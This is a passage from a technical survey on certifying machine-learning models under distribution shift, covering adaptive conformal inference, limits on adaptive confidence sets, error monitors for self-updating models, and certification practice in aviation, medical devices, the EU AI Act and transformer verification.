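The calibration images were clean, and the test images came from ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise or fog at five levels of severity. The table shows results for the mildest motion blur. The fourth column is the share of calibration sets that gave at least 90% coverage, and the last is the share whose threshold admitted all 1,000 classes.

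| Method | Budget | Average coverage | Sets reaching 90% | Median set size | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | none | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Conformal | η = 0.008 | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Wasserstein DRO | η = 0.008 | 91.8% | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Conformal, average guarantee only | η = 0.002, ρ = 0.02 | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Conformal | η = 0.002, ρ = 0.02 | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
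| Wasserstein DRO | η = 0.002, ρ = 0.02 | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

DRO often admits every class here because it adds a fixed amount to the threshold, which can push it above 1, and the score (1 minus a probability) is never higher than 1. This doesn't happen with turning cars, where the score is a distance in meters. The methods in the last two rows restored coverage there to 96.9% and 94.1% by enlarging the predicted circle's radius from 20 meters to 37 and 33 meters, respectively.

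The coverage on ImageNet-C is weaker evidence than it looks. The experimenters chose the budget in the last three rows so that the average-guarantee method would reach 90% at the mildest severity, which requires labelled images from the shifted distribution. The DRO radius was also a design choice, not a proven bound. At higher severities the same budgets were too small and every method's coverage fell, with split conformal prediction's falling to 50% under the strongest noise.

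### Adjusting the level after each error

When labels arrive soon after each prediction, the method can correct itself without a budget or a likelihood ratio. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) replace the fixed error level α with a working level α_t. After each prediction, they set

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The next set uses the quantile at level 1 − α_{t+1}. For α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss.

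The long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) holds for any data sequence, even one that an adversary chooses:

|average error rate after T steps − α| ≤ [max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT).

The proof relies on α_t staying close to the range from 0 to 1. If α_t drops below 0, the set contains every label, so a miss is impossible and α_t rises. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and α_t falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The updates γ(α − e_t) sum to the total change in α_t. This change is bounded, so dividing the sum by γT gives the result.

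For α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.91/(0.01 × 1,000) = 0.091 after 1,000 steps and 0.0091 after 10,000. The error rate is therefore at most 19.1% after 1,000 steps and 10.9% after 10,000. A larger step size tightens the bound and speeds up adaptation, but makes the set sizes vary more. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments.

In one experiment, the task was to predict vote totals in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election, with the counties ordered by time zone. Coverage with a fixed level dropped well below 90% whenever the time zone changed, while ACI's stayed close to 90%. In another, the task was to predict the volatility of stock prices. ACI maintained its coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, while the fixed level did not. Dividing each error by the predicted volatility kept the scores fairly stable over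 time, and without this step ACI's coverage varied much more.

ACI needs the true label after every prediction. Gibbs and Candès leave open what to do when labels arrive late or in large batches, as they might for a medical diagnosis.

### What the average can hide

A method can meet the long-run guarantee with useless prediction sets. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses as a baseline a "trivial predictor" that outputs only full and empty sets on a fixed schedule. If it repeats a cycle of nine full sets and one empty set, exactly 90% of the sets in each cycle contain the right answer, whatever the data. Choosing the full set at random with 90% probability, and the empty set otherwise, even gives 90% coverage at each step.

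*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore also measures regret. Suppose each set is an interval around a prediction. For a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the radius falls short of the true answer, and 0.1 for each unit by which it is larger than necessary. Regret is the method's total loss minus that of the best fixed radius chosen with hindsight. ACI with a suitable step size has regret of order √T, while the trivial predictor's regret can grow in proportion to T.

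Keeping prediction sets small can conflict with the error target. Srinivas (2025) proves in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* that, for exchangeable data, one method can nearly achieve the target coverage with intervals no longer than the best fixed interval. But on arbitrary sequences, any method that keeps its average interval length within a given factor of the best fixed interval's length must sometimes make several times more errors than the target allows.

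Very tight control of the average also has a drawback when the data never change. With step size 0.01, ACI's error count stays within 91 of its target after any number of steps. The error count of an ideal method, which knows the distribution and has exactly 90% coverage at every step, varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.09T) after T steps, or 300 after a million. ACI can stay within 91 only by repeatedly moving its coverage away from 90%.

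Suppose a method must keep its average error rate over T steps within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every data sequence. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, November 2026) determines how closely such a method can also keep its coverage to the target at each step when the data are independent draws from one distribution. The smallest sum of the differences at each step that any method can guarantee grows as √T for β up to 1/2, which is no worse than split conformal prediction, and as T^β for larger β. Gui and colleagues achieve these rates by running split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the long-run limit requires it.

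ACI with gradually shrinking step sizes does worse because its total grows as T^((1+β)/2). For β = 1/2 and T = 10,000, the total is 1,000 instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

### Guarantees over shorter intervals

If the data change abruptly, coverage can be poor for a while after the change even when its average over the whole period is good. The best step size depends on how fast the data change, which users seldom know. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends ACI by combining copies of it that use different step sizes. Under a smoothness condition, it bounds the coverage error over short intervals, and users do not need to know the size of the shift.

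Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that this method's regret bound is near-optimal for only one interval length at a time. Their method starts a new copy at every step, with a lifetime proportional to the largest power of 2 that divides the step number, so a copy started at step 8 lasts eight times as long as one started at step 7. The method then averages the radii of the active copies, giving more weight to those that have done well recently. Its regret over any interval of length k is at most of order √k, up to logarithmic factors, for all k simultaneously. Each copy still needs a label after every prediction.

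These methods do not recompute past scores when the model changes, so the threshold may depend on outdated scores for a while after a shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past predictions as the model learns from new data. In one simulation with a 90% target, combining this with ACI gave 90.5% coverage with intervals 2.9 units wide. ACI with each of four models that did not revise past predictions gave coverage between 91.4% and 95.8%, with widths between 3.9 and 6.3.

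### Models that read a sliding window

In many models of video, speech or sensor data, each prediction depends on the last w inputs. Changing one input can affect w predictions, so a certificate that treats the predictions as independent is invalid.

The noise argument of Kumar and colleagues can account for this. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input in the window, with fresh noise for each prediction. If the inputs in a window move by distances d₁ to d_w, the whole window moves by √(d₁² + … + d_w²). The chance of a right answer falls by at most ψ of that distance, where ψ(t) = 2Φ(t/(2σ)) − 1 as before. Each input appears in at most w windows, and ψ(√s) is concave in s, so Jensen's inequality limits the fall in average accuracy over the stream to

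ψ(√w · d),

where d is the root-mean-square change per input. For σ = 0.5 and d = 0.1, accuracy falls by at most 8 percentage points if the model reads one input at a time, 25 points with a window of 10 and 68 points with a window of 100. The length of the stream doesn't matter.

This certificate needs no labels during use, but d must be bounded, the changes must not alter the correct answers, and the model's weights must stay fixed. If the model learns from the stream, a changed input can affect its predictions long after leaving the window.

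### Monitoring a model that updates itself

Test-time adaptation updates a model's weights using the unlabelled inputs it meets in use. This can help after a shift, but it can also make the model worse, and a certificate for the original weights no longer applies. A monitor can raise an alarm when the error rate exceeds a limit α. One simple design starts with the number 1 and, after each labelled prediction, multiplies it by

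1 + λ(e − α),

where e is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For α = 10% and λ = 2, an error multiplies the number by 2.8 and a right answer multiplies it by 0.8. The alarm sounds when the number reaches 100.

If the chance of an error is at most 10% at every step, given everything that has happened so far, the expected value of the number never rises. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/100, however long the monitor runs. The model may change after every input, as long as it makes each prediction before seeing the label. If the error rate is 30% from the start, the alarm typically sounds after about 30 labelled predictions, compared with about 170 if the rate is 20%.

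The monitor's number shrinks while the model does well, which delays later alarms. After 1,000 predictions with a 10% error rate, a rise to 30% would typically take about 670 more predictions to detect. Starting new monitors at regular intervals solves this delay, provided their false-alarm probabilities add up to no more than the permitted total.

A separate bound can show that the error rate on past predictions was low, which the absence of an alarm does not prove. With 1,000 labeled predictions, there is at most a 1% chance that their average error probability exceeds the observed error rate by more than 4.8 percentage points, even if the model and the data changed at every step.

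Both guarantees still hold when only a random 5% of predictions are labelled, although collecting the 30 labels in the example then takes about 600 predictions. Without any labels, a monitor must use a substitute such as the model's confidence. This is risky because some adaptation methods train the model to be more confident on new inputs, so confidence can rise while accuracy falls. The alarm's guarantee then depends on an assumed link between confidence and error, which users can test only by labelling some of the data.

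## Why adapting and certifying conflict

Conformal prediction guarantees a success rate averaged over many predictions. A more useful method would adapt to unknown conditions and also certify how close its answer is to the truth in the case at hand. Statisticians have studied whether this is possible in problems simple enough for exact theorems, such as recovering a curve of unknown smoothness from noisy measurements. Adaptive estimators work well on this problem, but an equally adaptive certificate often can't exist.

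The certificate here is a confidence set, a region computed from the data. It is honest if it contains the truth with at least the stated probability, say 95%, for every truth the model allows. It is adaptive if it also shrinks as fast as the best possible estimation error whenever the truth is easy to estimate.

### Ten thousand noisy measurements

Suppose θ is an unknown list of 10,000 numbers, and we measure each number once, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The distance from the raw measurements to θ is about √10,000 = 100, and no estimation method gets much closer for every θ. The standard 95% confidence ball has radius 101.

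A thresholding estimator replaces every measurement between −4.3 and 4.3 with zero and keeps the rest. If θ is zero, this estimator returns exactly zero 84% of the time, so its error is usually 0 instead of 100.

Suppose instead that every coordinate of θ is either 0.1 or −0.1, with randomly chosen signs. This θ is at distance 10 from zero, but the noise hides such small values, so the estimator again usually returns zero and is wrong by 10. To certify a smaller error, we would have to distinguish this case from θ = 0. The sum of the squared measurements averages 10,000 when θ = 0 and 10,100 here, but noise makes it vary by about 141 in both cases. For any test, the error probabilities in the two cases add up to at least 59%.

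With an honest 95% set C, we could test whether θ is zero. We would conclude that it is not if C contains a point at distance 10 from zero.

1. If the coordinates are ±0.1, C contains θ at least 95% of the time, so the test is wrong at most 5% of the time.
2. The test must therefore be wrong at least 54% of the time when θ is zero.
3. C misses zero at most 5% of the time. In the remaining 49%, C contains both zero and a point 10 away, so it is at least 10 across.

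Even when θ is zero, an honest ball has a radius of at least 5 about half the time. For n coordinates, the smallest possible radius is of order n^(1/4), or 10 here, compared with √n = 100 in the worst case. *Adaptive Confidence Balls* (Cai and Low, 2006) proves an explicit lower bound of this kind that holds for every true vector.

Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, show how to reach this order. They add artificial noise to one copy of the measurements and subtract the same noise from another, which gives two independent copies, each with noise variance 2. They compute an estimate from the first copy, using any estimator, and sum the squared differences between the second copy and the estimate. Subtracting the 20,000 that noise contributes on average leaves an estimate of the squared distance from the estimate to θ. If the estimate is exactly right,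 the 95% radius is typically about 22.

Baraud (2004), in *Confidence Balls in Gaussian Regression*, instead tests a list of simple models and uses the smallest confidence ball belonging to an accepted model. In his simulations with 1,000 measurements, the ball had radius 10.9 for the simplest model and 34 when no simple model fitted. For a cosine curve, the method accepted the simplest model in 82 of 100 runs. The coverage guarantee doesn't require the accepted model to be true, because the radius allows for deviations from the model that the test could have missed.

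### Confidence bands for curves

A confidence band has to contain an unknown curve at every point. Let the curve have smoothness s and a known size limit B. For s below 1, this means roughly that the curve changes by at most B·hˢ over a distance h, and larger values of s restrict its derivatives. From n observations, the best achievable maximum error is of order

(log n/n)^(s/(2s+1)).

Ignoring constants, the rate with a million observations is 0.061 for s = 1/2 and 0.011 for s = 2. Adaptive estimators achieve both rates without knowing s.

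Mark Low proved in 1997 that honest confidence intervals for the value of a probability density at a single point can't adapt to the density's smoothness. As Patschkowski and Rohde (2016) explain in *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands*, an honest interval whose length depends on the data is no shorter on average than a fixed one designed for the roughest case. *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) states the result for bands, using two smoothness levels r < s. If a band is honest for all curves of smoothness r, then as the sample grows, its expected width on curves of smoothness s eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the best rate for those smoother curves.

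The obstacle for a band is a narrow bump on an otherwise flat curve. With smoothness r, a bump of height h can be as narrow as h^(1/r), so only about n·h^(1/r) observations fall on it. We can detect it at a known location if h² times this number is large. If the location is unknown, the product must exceed about log n, because noise alone creates some apparent bumps. Solving for h gives

h = (log n/n)^(r/(2r+1)),

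which is the error rate for rough curves. With r = 1/2 and a million observations, bumps of height up to about 0.06 can go unnoticed anywhere, so an honest band has to leave room for them everywhere, even if the curve is flat. Massé and Meiniel (2018), in *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model*, write out this reduction for measurements at evenly spaced points with known noise variance.

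Hoffmann and Nickl determine how much of the model one must remove for an adaptive band to exist. They exclude every rough curve within distance ρ of some smooth curve. If B is known, an honest adaptive band exists exactly when ρ is at least of the order of the rough rate, about 0.06 in the example. The band is centered on an adaptive estimate and is narrow or wide depending on a test of whether the curve is close to a smooth one.

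Hoffmann and Nickl also show that the excluded curves have a vanishing probability when curves are generated at random in a natural way. This makes the exclusion plausible, but we can't confirm from the data that a particular curve is not among those excluded.

If we require only that coverage approach 95% for each fixed curve as n grows, adaptive bands exist without excluding any curves. But the amount of data needed to get close to 95% depends on the unknown curve, so users can't tell whether they have enough.

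### Mean-square error

The conflict is milder if we measure the error by its mean square over the whole curve. A narrow bump then adds little to the error, and a deviation spread across the curve is easier to detect because we can combine evidence from many points.

For a model that allows every smoothness from β upward, Robins and van der Vaart's sets adapt fully up to smoothness 2β. Beyond that, the radius stays at n^(−β/(2β+1/2)). The table shows the root-mean-square rates for β = 1 and a million observations, ignoring constants:

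| True smoothness | Error of an adaptive estimator | Radius of an honest set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1.5 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | 0.0022 | 0.0040 |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 |

Bull and Nickl (2011), in *Adaptive Confidence Sets in L^2*, prove the matching result for probability densities with two smoothness levels r < s, where r exceeds 1/2 and the size limit is known. If s is at most 2r, no densities have to be excluded. If s is larger, one has to exclude the rough densities within about n^(−r/(2r+1/2)) of a smooth one. Without a size limit, adapting beyond 2r is impossible even if coverage only has to hold eventually for each fixed density.

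### When the noise level is unknown

The honest sets for the 10,000 measurements subtract a known amount of noise. Suppose we know only that the noise variance is between 0.9 and 1. If θ is zero and the noise variance is 1, the measurements are standard Gaussian. If the coordinates of θ are random Gaussians with variance 0.1 and the noise variance is 0.9, the measurements have exactly the same distribution. In this second case, θ is about √1,000 ≈ 32 from zero. An honest 95% set must usually contain both zero and this random θ, so nearly 90% of the time it is at least 31 across. More generally, Baraud proves that if the variance is uncertain by a fraction η, the squared radius is at least of order ηn.

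In matrix completion, how the data are collected can determine whether certification is possible. *Adaptive confidence sets for matrix completion* (Carpentier, Klopp and colleagues, 2017) compares two models of how film ratings arrive. In one, each rating is for a randomly drawn entry of the matrix, and entries can repeat. In the other, each entry appears at most once. Estimators that adapt to the unknown rank are about equally accurate in both models, and honest adaptive confidence sets exist in both if the noise variance is known.

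If the noise variance is unknown, adaptive confidence sets exist only in the model that allows repeated ratings of an entry. Suppose the estimate for an entry is wrong by 1 and the data contain two ratings of that entry with independent noise. If we subtract the estimate from each rating and multiply the two differences, the noise cancels on average and the product averages 1² = 1. Averaging such products over all repeated entries estimates the squared error without knowledge of the variance. Carpentier and colleagues compute the estimate from half of the ratings and look for repeats in the other half. With 100,000 ratings of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, that second half contains about 1,250 pairs of ratings of the same entry.

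If no user rates the same film twice, a small additional pattern in the matrix can look like extra noise. For large square matrices, Carpentier and colleagues prove that no honest confidence set adapts to ranks far below √k, where k is the largest rank the model allows. The theorem assumes enough ratings and that k grows no faster than m^(1/3), where m is the number of rows. They suggest encouraging users to rate films more than once. A second rating helps only if its noise is independent of the noise in the first, and it may not be if the user remembers the earlier score.

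### When some of the data may be corrupt

An unknown share of bad data creates a similar problem. Suppose we want the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, and up to 5% of the measurements may be arbitrary. The median has an error of order 1/√n + ε, where ε is the actual share of bad data, and computing it doesn't require knowing ε. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, prove that the best honest interval has a length of order

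1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

The first term remains even if all the data are clean, because contaminated data from a Gaussian with a slightly different mean could look almost the same. The difference would show only in the tails, where there are few measurements. For 10,000 clean measurements, Luo and Gao's formula gives an interval of about ±0.62, compared with ±0.02 for the classical interval, which assumes clean data. The theorem gives only the order of the best length, so a better formula might be considerably shorter at this sample size. For large enough samples, though, halving the length requires raising the sample size to the fourth power.

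Computation is a further obstacle when the mean has many coordinates. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) study algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages. They prove that, for a mean with d coordinates, computing a confidence set of diameter 1/√m requires either exponentially many such averages or averages so precise that estimating them takes about dᵐ samples, up to a constant in the exponent. They also give an algorithm whose running time grows in this way. Halving the diameter therefore quadruples the exponent. By contrast, fast algorithms can estimate the mean itself without knowing ε.

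### Coverage at every input

Another goal is a prediction set that contains the right answer with 90% probability at every individual input. No method can do this usefully without assumptions about the data. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) reviews this result and studies a weaker goal.

The proof resembles the argument about bumps. Assume that no single input has positive probability. Pick an input x and any number y, and change the distribution so that inputs extremely close to x always have the label y. If this neighborhood is small enough, the calibration data almost certainly contain no example from it, so the method behaves as before. Its set at x must therefore contain y with nearly 90% probability. This holds for every y, so the expected length of the set is infinite.

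The weaker goal is 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs. A simple method is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most 0.5/5 = 10% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that sets with the 90% group guarantee can't be shorter on average than the best sets with 99.5% overall coverage. If only a few groups matter and users can name them in advance, calibrating separately within each group is much more efficient.

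### Four ways out

One option is to rule out the hard cases by assumption. For example, assuming that a dose-response curve can only rise can rule out many hidden bumps. Another common assumption is self-similarity, which loosely means that a curve's roughness at fine scales also appears at coarser scales, where the data can reveal it. Such assumptions can exclude ordinary cases by accident. Patschkowski and Rohde point out that requiring self-similarity on every small interval would exclude a triangular density, because its sides are straight, and they use a weaker condition. Support for such assumptions has to come mostly from knowledge of the application, since the data can't reliably reveal the excluded cases.

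Users can also accept a guarantee that holds only on average. Split conformal prediction averages over inputs, and adaptive conformal inference averages over time. These guarantees need far weaker assumptions, but the errors may all fall on one small group or within one week.

Refusing to answer, as TDS and PQ learners do, protects users from some errors but may withhold many correct answers. In the example with 10,000 measurements, consider a method that may refuse but can issue a false certificate no more than 5% of the time. The testing argument, applied to coordinates of ±0.05, shows that when θ is zero, this method can certify an error below 2.5 at most 14% of the time, even though the thresholding estimate is exactly right 84% of the time. TDS and PQ learners can accept more often because they restrict the possible labelling rules.

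The remaining option is to freeze the system and measure its average loss on fresh labelled data, which works however complicated the model is. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because prediction error is easier to certify than distance from the true parameter. For a frozen estimate of θ and one fresh set of measurements, the average squared prediction error is the noise variance plus the squared distance to θ divided by 10,000. If the estimate is right, we can measure this average to within about 0.014, which is precise enough for most purposes. But recovering the squared distance multiplies that uncertainty by 10,000, to about 141, so a distance of about 12 could go unnoticed. A frozen system also stops learning, and any update requires a new certificate.

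### What applies to neural networks

The lower bounds limit what any method, including a neural network, can guarantee. If someone fits a network to noisy measurements of a curve and claims an honest confidence band for all curves of a given smoothness, Low's theorem applies to that band. The matrix completion theorem likewise applies to a neural recommender whose confidence set is meant to be honest for every matrix in the model.

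The result on individual inputs applies even more widely because it makes no assumption about how the model works. It does require that no single input has positive probability, which is not strictly true of digital images and texts because they are discrete. But the same argument works for any input that is unlikely to appear in the calibration data. For a classifier, the result means that the prediction set must contain each possible label with nearly the stated probability.

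None of these theorems limits network verification or the certified radius from randomized smoothing. Those methods certify the behavior of a function that anyone can evaluate, so they don't need to estimate a hidden truth, and their main difficulty is computation.

The conflict between adapting and certifying is mostly an analogy when applied to a network that updates itself as its data change. The theorems about curves don't show that a diagnostic model adapting to a new hospital's scans can't certify its accuracy there. Proving that would mean specifying the possible shifts and finding two that produce nearly the same data but require different answers. If the scans have no labels and the labelling rule can change arbitrarily, flipping every label gives such a pair. For a narrower set of realistic shifts, one has to check case by case whether such a pair exists.

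## Certificates in aviation, medicine and language models

Safety-critical industries usually freeze a model before certifying it. Delseny and colleagues limited their white paper to models that finish training before they enter service, which they called a reasonable first step toward certification. Even with a frozen model, engineers have to choose what to prove, and an authority has to decide how much weight to give the proof. Eventually, someone will also want to update the model.

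### Choosing what to prove

The collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition show how narrow a proved property can be. They come from ACAS Xu, a system for drones whose designers computed the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers then trained the networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

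*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks. One is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The formal version covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, so a proof of it does not constrain the output at 1,900 feet. Each property also concerns a single piece of advice. A network could satisfy all ten and still alternate between left and right turns until the aircraft collided, and ruling that out requires a model of how aircraft move.

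The language for writing specifications also limits which properties can be verified. Ladner and colleagues explain that the verification competition's old format could not express a property involving two runs of the same network until a new version fixed this in 2026. The old format also lacked sines and cosines, which a benchmark about power grids needs, so the benchmark's designers built the check into the network. If they had made a mistake in doing so, a verifier would have produced a valid proof of a property they did not intend.

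EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace studied an application closer to daily operations in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023). Their network estimates from sensor readings how long a mechanical part, such as a bearing, will last. Collins also gave the competition three networks for this task, with three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate stays within limits when 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs are off by 5% to 40%.
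- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- If-then rules: for given ranges of readings, the estimate lies in an expected range.

An engineer can justify such properties from knowledge of the part. For example, a more worn bearing should not get a longer predicted life. But the first two kinds apply only near recorded examples that a script picks at random, so proving them all would still leave most possible flights uncovered.

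### What aviation authorities ask for

Traditional aviation software starts from written requirements, and engineers check the program against them. But no requirement specifies the individual weights of a neural network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the existing standards are insufficient for AI because data, rather than requirements, now drive development.

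EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) covers systems that assist or work alongside people. It lists robustness and the absence of unintended behavior among the main challenges, and describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 12, adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present.

EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, but binding rules are further off. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the specifications to the rules for each area of aviation.

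EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, suggests asking an applicant where the intended operating domain ends, whether the evidence includes abnormal conditions, and how the operator will notice that the data have drifted. A network certificate helps with the question about abnormal conditions but hardly at all with the one about drift.

The same paper has a sensible rule for AI tools. A tool may not need its own approval if someone independently verifies all its output, but it does need approval if people rely on that output unchecked. By that reasoning, an AI that writes checkable proofs is easier to accept than one that only outputs a verdict.

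### Why an update voids earlier evidence

A certificate applies to one particular function. Suppose a verifier has proved that the margin stays above b over a set of inputs, and an update changes each score by at most d over that set. The new margin then stays above b − 2d. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.2, this bound is 0.1, so the new network is still certified. With d = 0.3, the bound is −0.1 and no longer proves robustness, although the new network may be just as robust. Finding a valid d requires bounding the difference between the two networks over the whole set, which is another verification problem.

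In practice, the certificate is one item in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a defined environment. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) classifies adaptive systems by what happens to this argument when the system changes itself. Its example is a water heater that becomes dangerous if the outflow stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds.

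| Type | How the heater adapts | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In any way, behind an independent cut-off | The cut-off works, and adaptation cannot affect it |
| I | Chooses among 10 controller settings | Every setting is safe in all permitted conditions |
| II | Chooses settings that are safe only for certain inflows | The current inflow qualifies, and the heater handles a violation safely or one is very unlikely |
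| III | Changes the weights and size of a neural network | The checks on each new network are suitable, and warning signs trigger a response |

The original evidence stays valid for types 0 and I because it already covers everything the heater may do. A type II heater might adopt an aggressive setting after confirming that the water is always below 2 °C, and the evidence then stops being valid if warmer water arrives.

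Only type III covers a network that keeps learning. The heater simulates each candidate network before using it, and resets itself if the water has recently spent too long within 5% of the limit. But simulations, like attacks, can miss a failure, so the argument depends heavily on monitoring.

The cut-off in type 0 is a runtime monitor, a separate program or device that watches the system and intervenes. It is easy to trust because a thermometer measures the danger directly. A drone that steers along a runway by camera may have no sensor that does this. For such a drone, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) presents a monitor that computes the probability that the aircraft is within two meters of the centerline. The monitor uses the camera images, the network's estimates and a check for unusual images.

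This probability comes from a statistical model fitted to simulator data, so it isn't a certificate. When the readings are unlike the simulator's, the model assigns equal probability to each of nine ranges of position. Seven of the nine lie within two meters, so the monitor would report 78% even with no information about position, and an alarm set to sound below 70% would not go off.

Asaadi and colleagues warn that a system that learns in operation can invalidate an assurance case already accepted for it. They would use the computed probability during a mission. They would revise the written argument only between missions, because its purpose is to convince people.

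US Navy researchers built a system that also retrains itself. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) keep one set of weights in reserve and train another on incoming data. The new set replaces the old one only if it meets the performance standards and the old one either fails them or does worse. The system can let a human veto the switch. Because live data have no labels, the monitor relies on confidence scores and similar substitutes.

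On images of rotated digits, retraining let the system handle a wider range of angles when the rotation changed slowly, but made little difference when it changed fast. Goodman and colleagues had not yet tested the component meant to certify future performance.

### Approving medical updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of updates before anyone has made them. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness needs a new review. A 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and changes that follow an approved plan need no further application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes three parts:

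1. A description of the planned modifications, such as retraining an image classifier to accept scans from another manufacturer's machines.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with the criteria it must meet.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

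Here the FDA approves a test and limits on the updates a manufacturer may submit to it. This avoids the problem of a certificate that covers only one set of weights, but repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate update will pass by luck. Suppose each inadequate update has a 5% chance of passing. If a manufacturer tries 20 of them on fresh test data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep that chance near 5%, each test can have only a 0.25% chance of passing an inadequate update. Under the usual bounds for average error, that takes about twice as much data per test.

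Reusing a test set is riskier than using it once, because developers gradually learn which changes improve the score. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that a model will work at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and safety components in certain regulated products. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to cause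 mistakes.

The article sets no radius, error rate or method of proof. A provider could offer a certificate or test results as evidence of robustness, but much depends on technical standards that European standards bodies are still developing.

The Act originally applied these requirements from August 2, 2026 to uses it lists itself, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Under that timetable, no provider has to comply with Article 15 at the end of 2026. For aviation, EASA has proposed specifications that turn this part of the Act into separate aviation rules.

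### Bounds for transformers

Language models are transformers, whose outputs are hard to bound because their attention layers multiply numbers that all depend on the input. Each word produces a query and a key, and the products of queries and keys determine how much each word draws on the others. In the simplest case, x·x with x between −1 and 1, the true range is 0 to 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated and gives −1 to 1.

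Many transformer verifiers use zonotopes, which track some of these dependencies between quantities. A zonotope describes a set of vectors as a center plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Quantities that share a number vary together, so if x lies between −1 and 1, x + (−x) is exactly 0, whereas bounding the two terms separately gives a range from −2 to 2. Products still need an approximation. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, uses linear bounds with adjustable parameters for the products in attention. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Duong and colleagues, is another recent attempt to bound transformers.

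*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that tiny input changes don't alter which next token (a word or piece of a word) GPT-2, a language model from 2019, ranks as most likely. Analyzing the scores of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary in detail would take too long, so the method analyzes the leading candidates closely and uses a Lipschitz bound for the rest.

The method also multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified two cases that an attack then overturned. A larger factor makes this less likely, but the result isn't a sound certificate unless someone proves that the factor is large enough.

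Other studies prove properties of a smaller or altered part of the model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) presents certificates for a single attention head of the smallest GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a model of GPT-2's size with a short program, then proves properties of the result over 1,280 fixed prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2.

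| Network | Parameters | What the verification covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier in the 2026 competition | 4,000 | 30 numbers that represent a sentence |
| ACAS Xu, each network | 13,000 | properties of five inputs |
| Vision transformers in the competition | 68,000–76,000 | pixel changes of up to 1/255 |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | small changes to inputs 8 tokens long |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | tiny input changes, with a safety factor |
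| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 tasks, some with one altered pixel |

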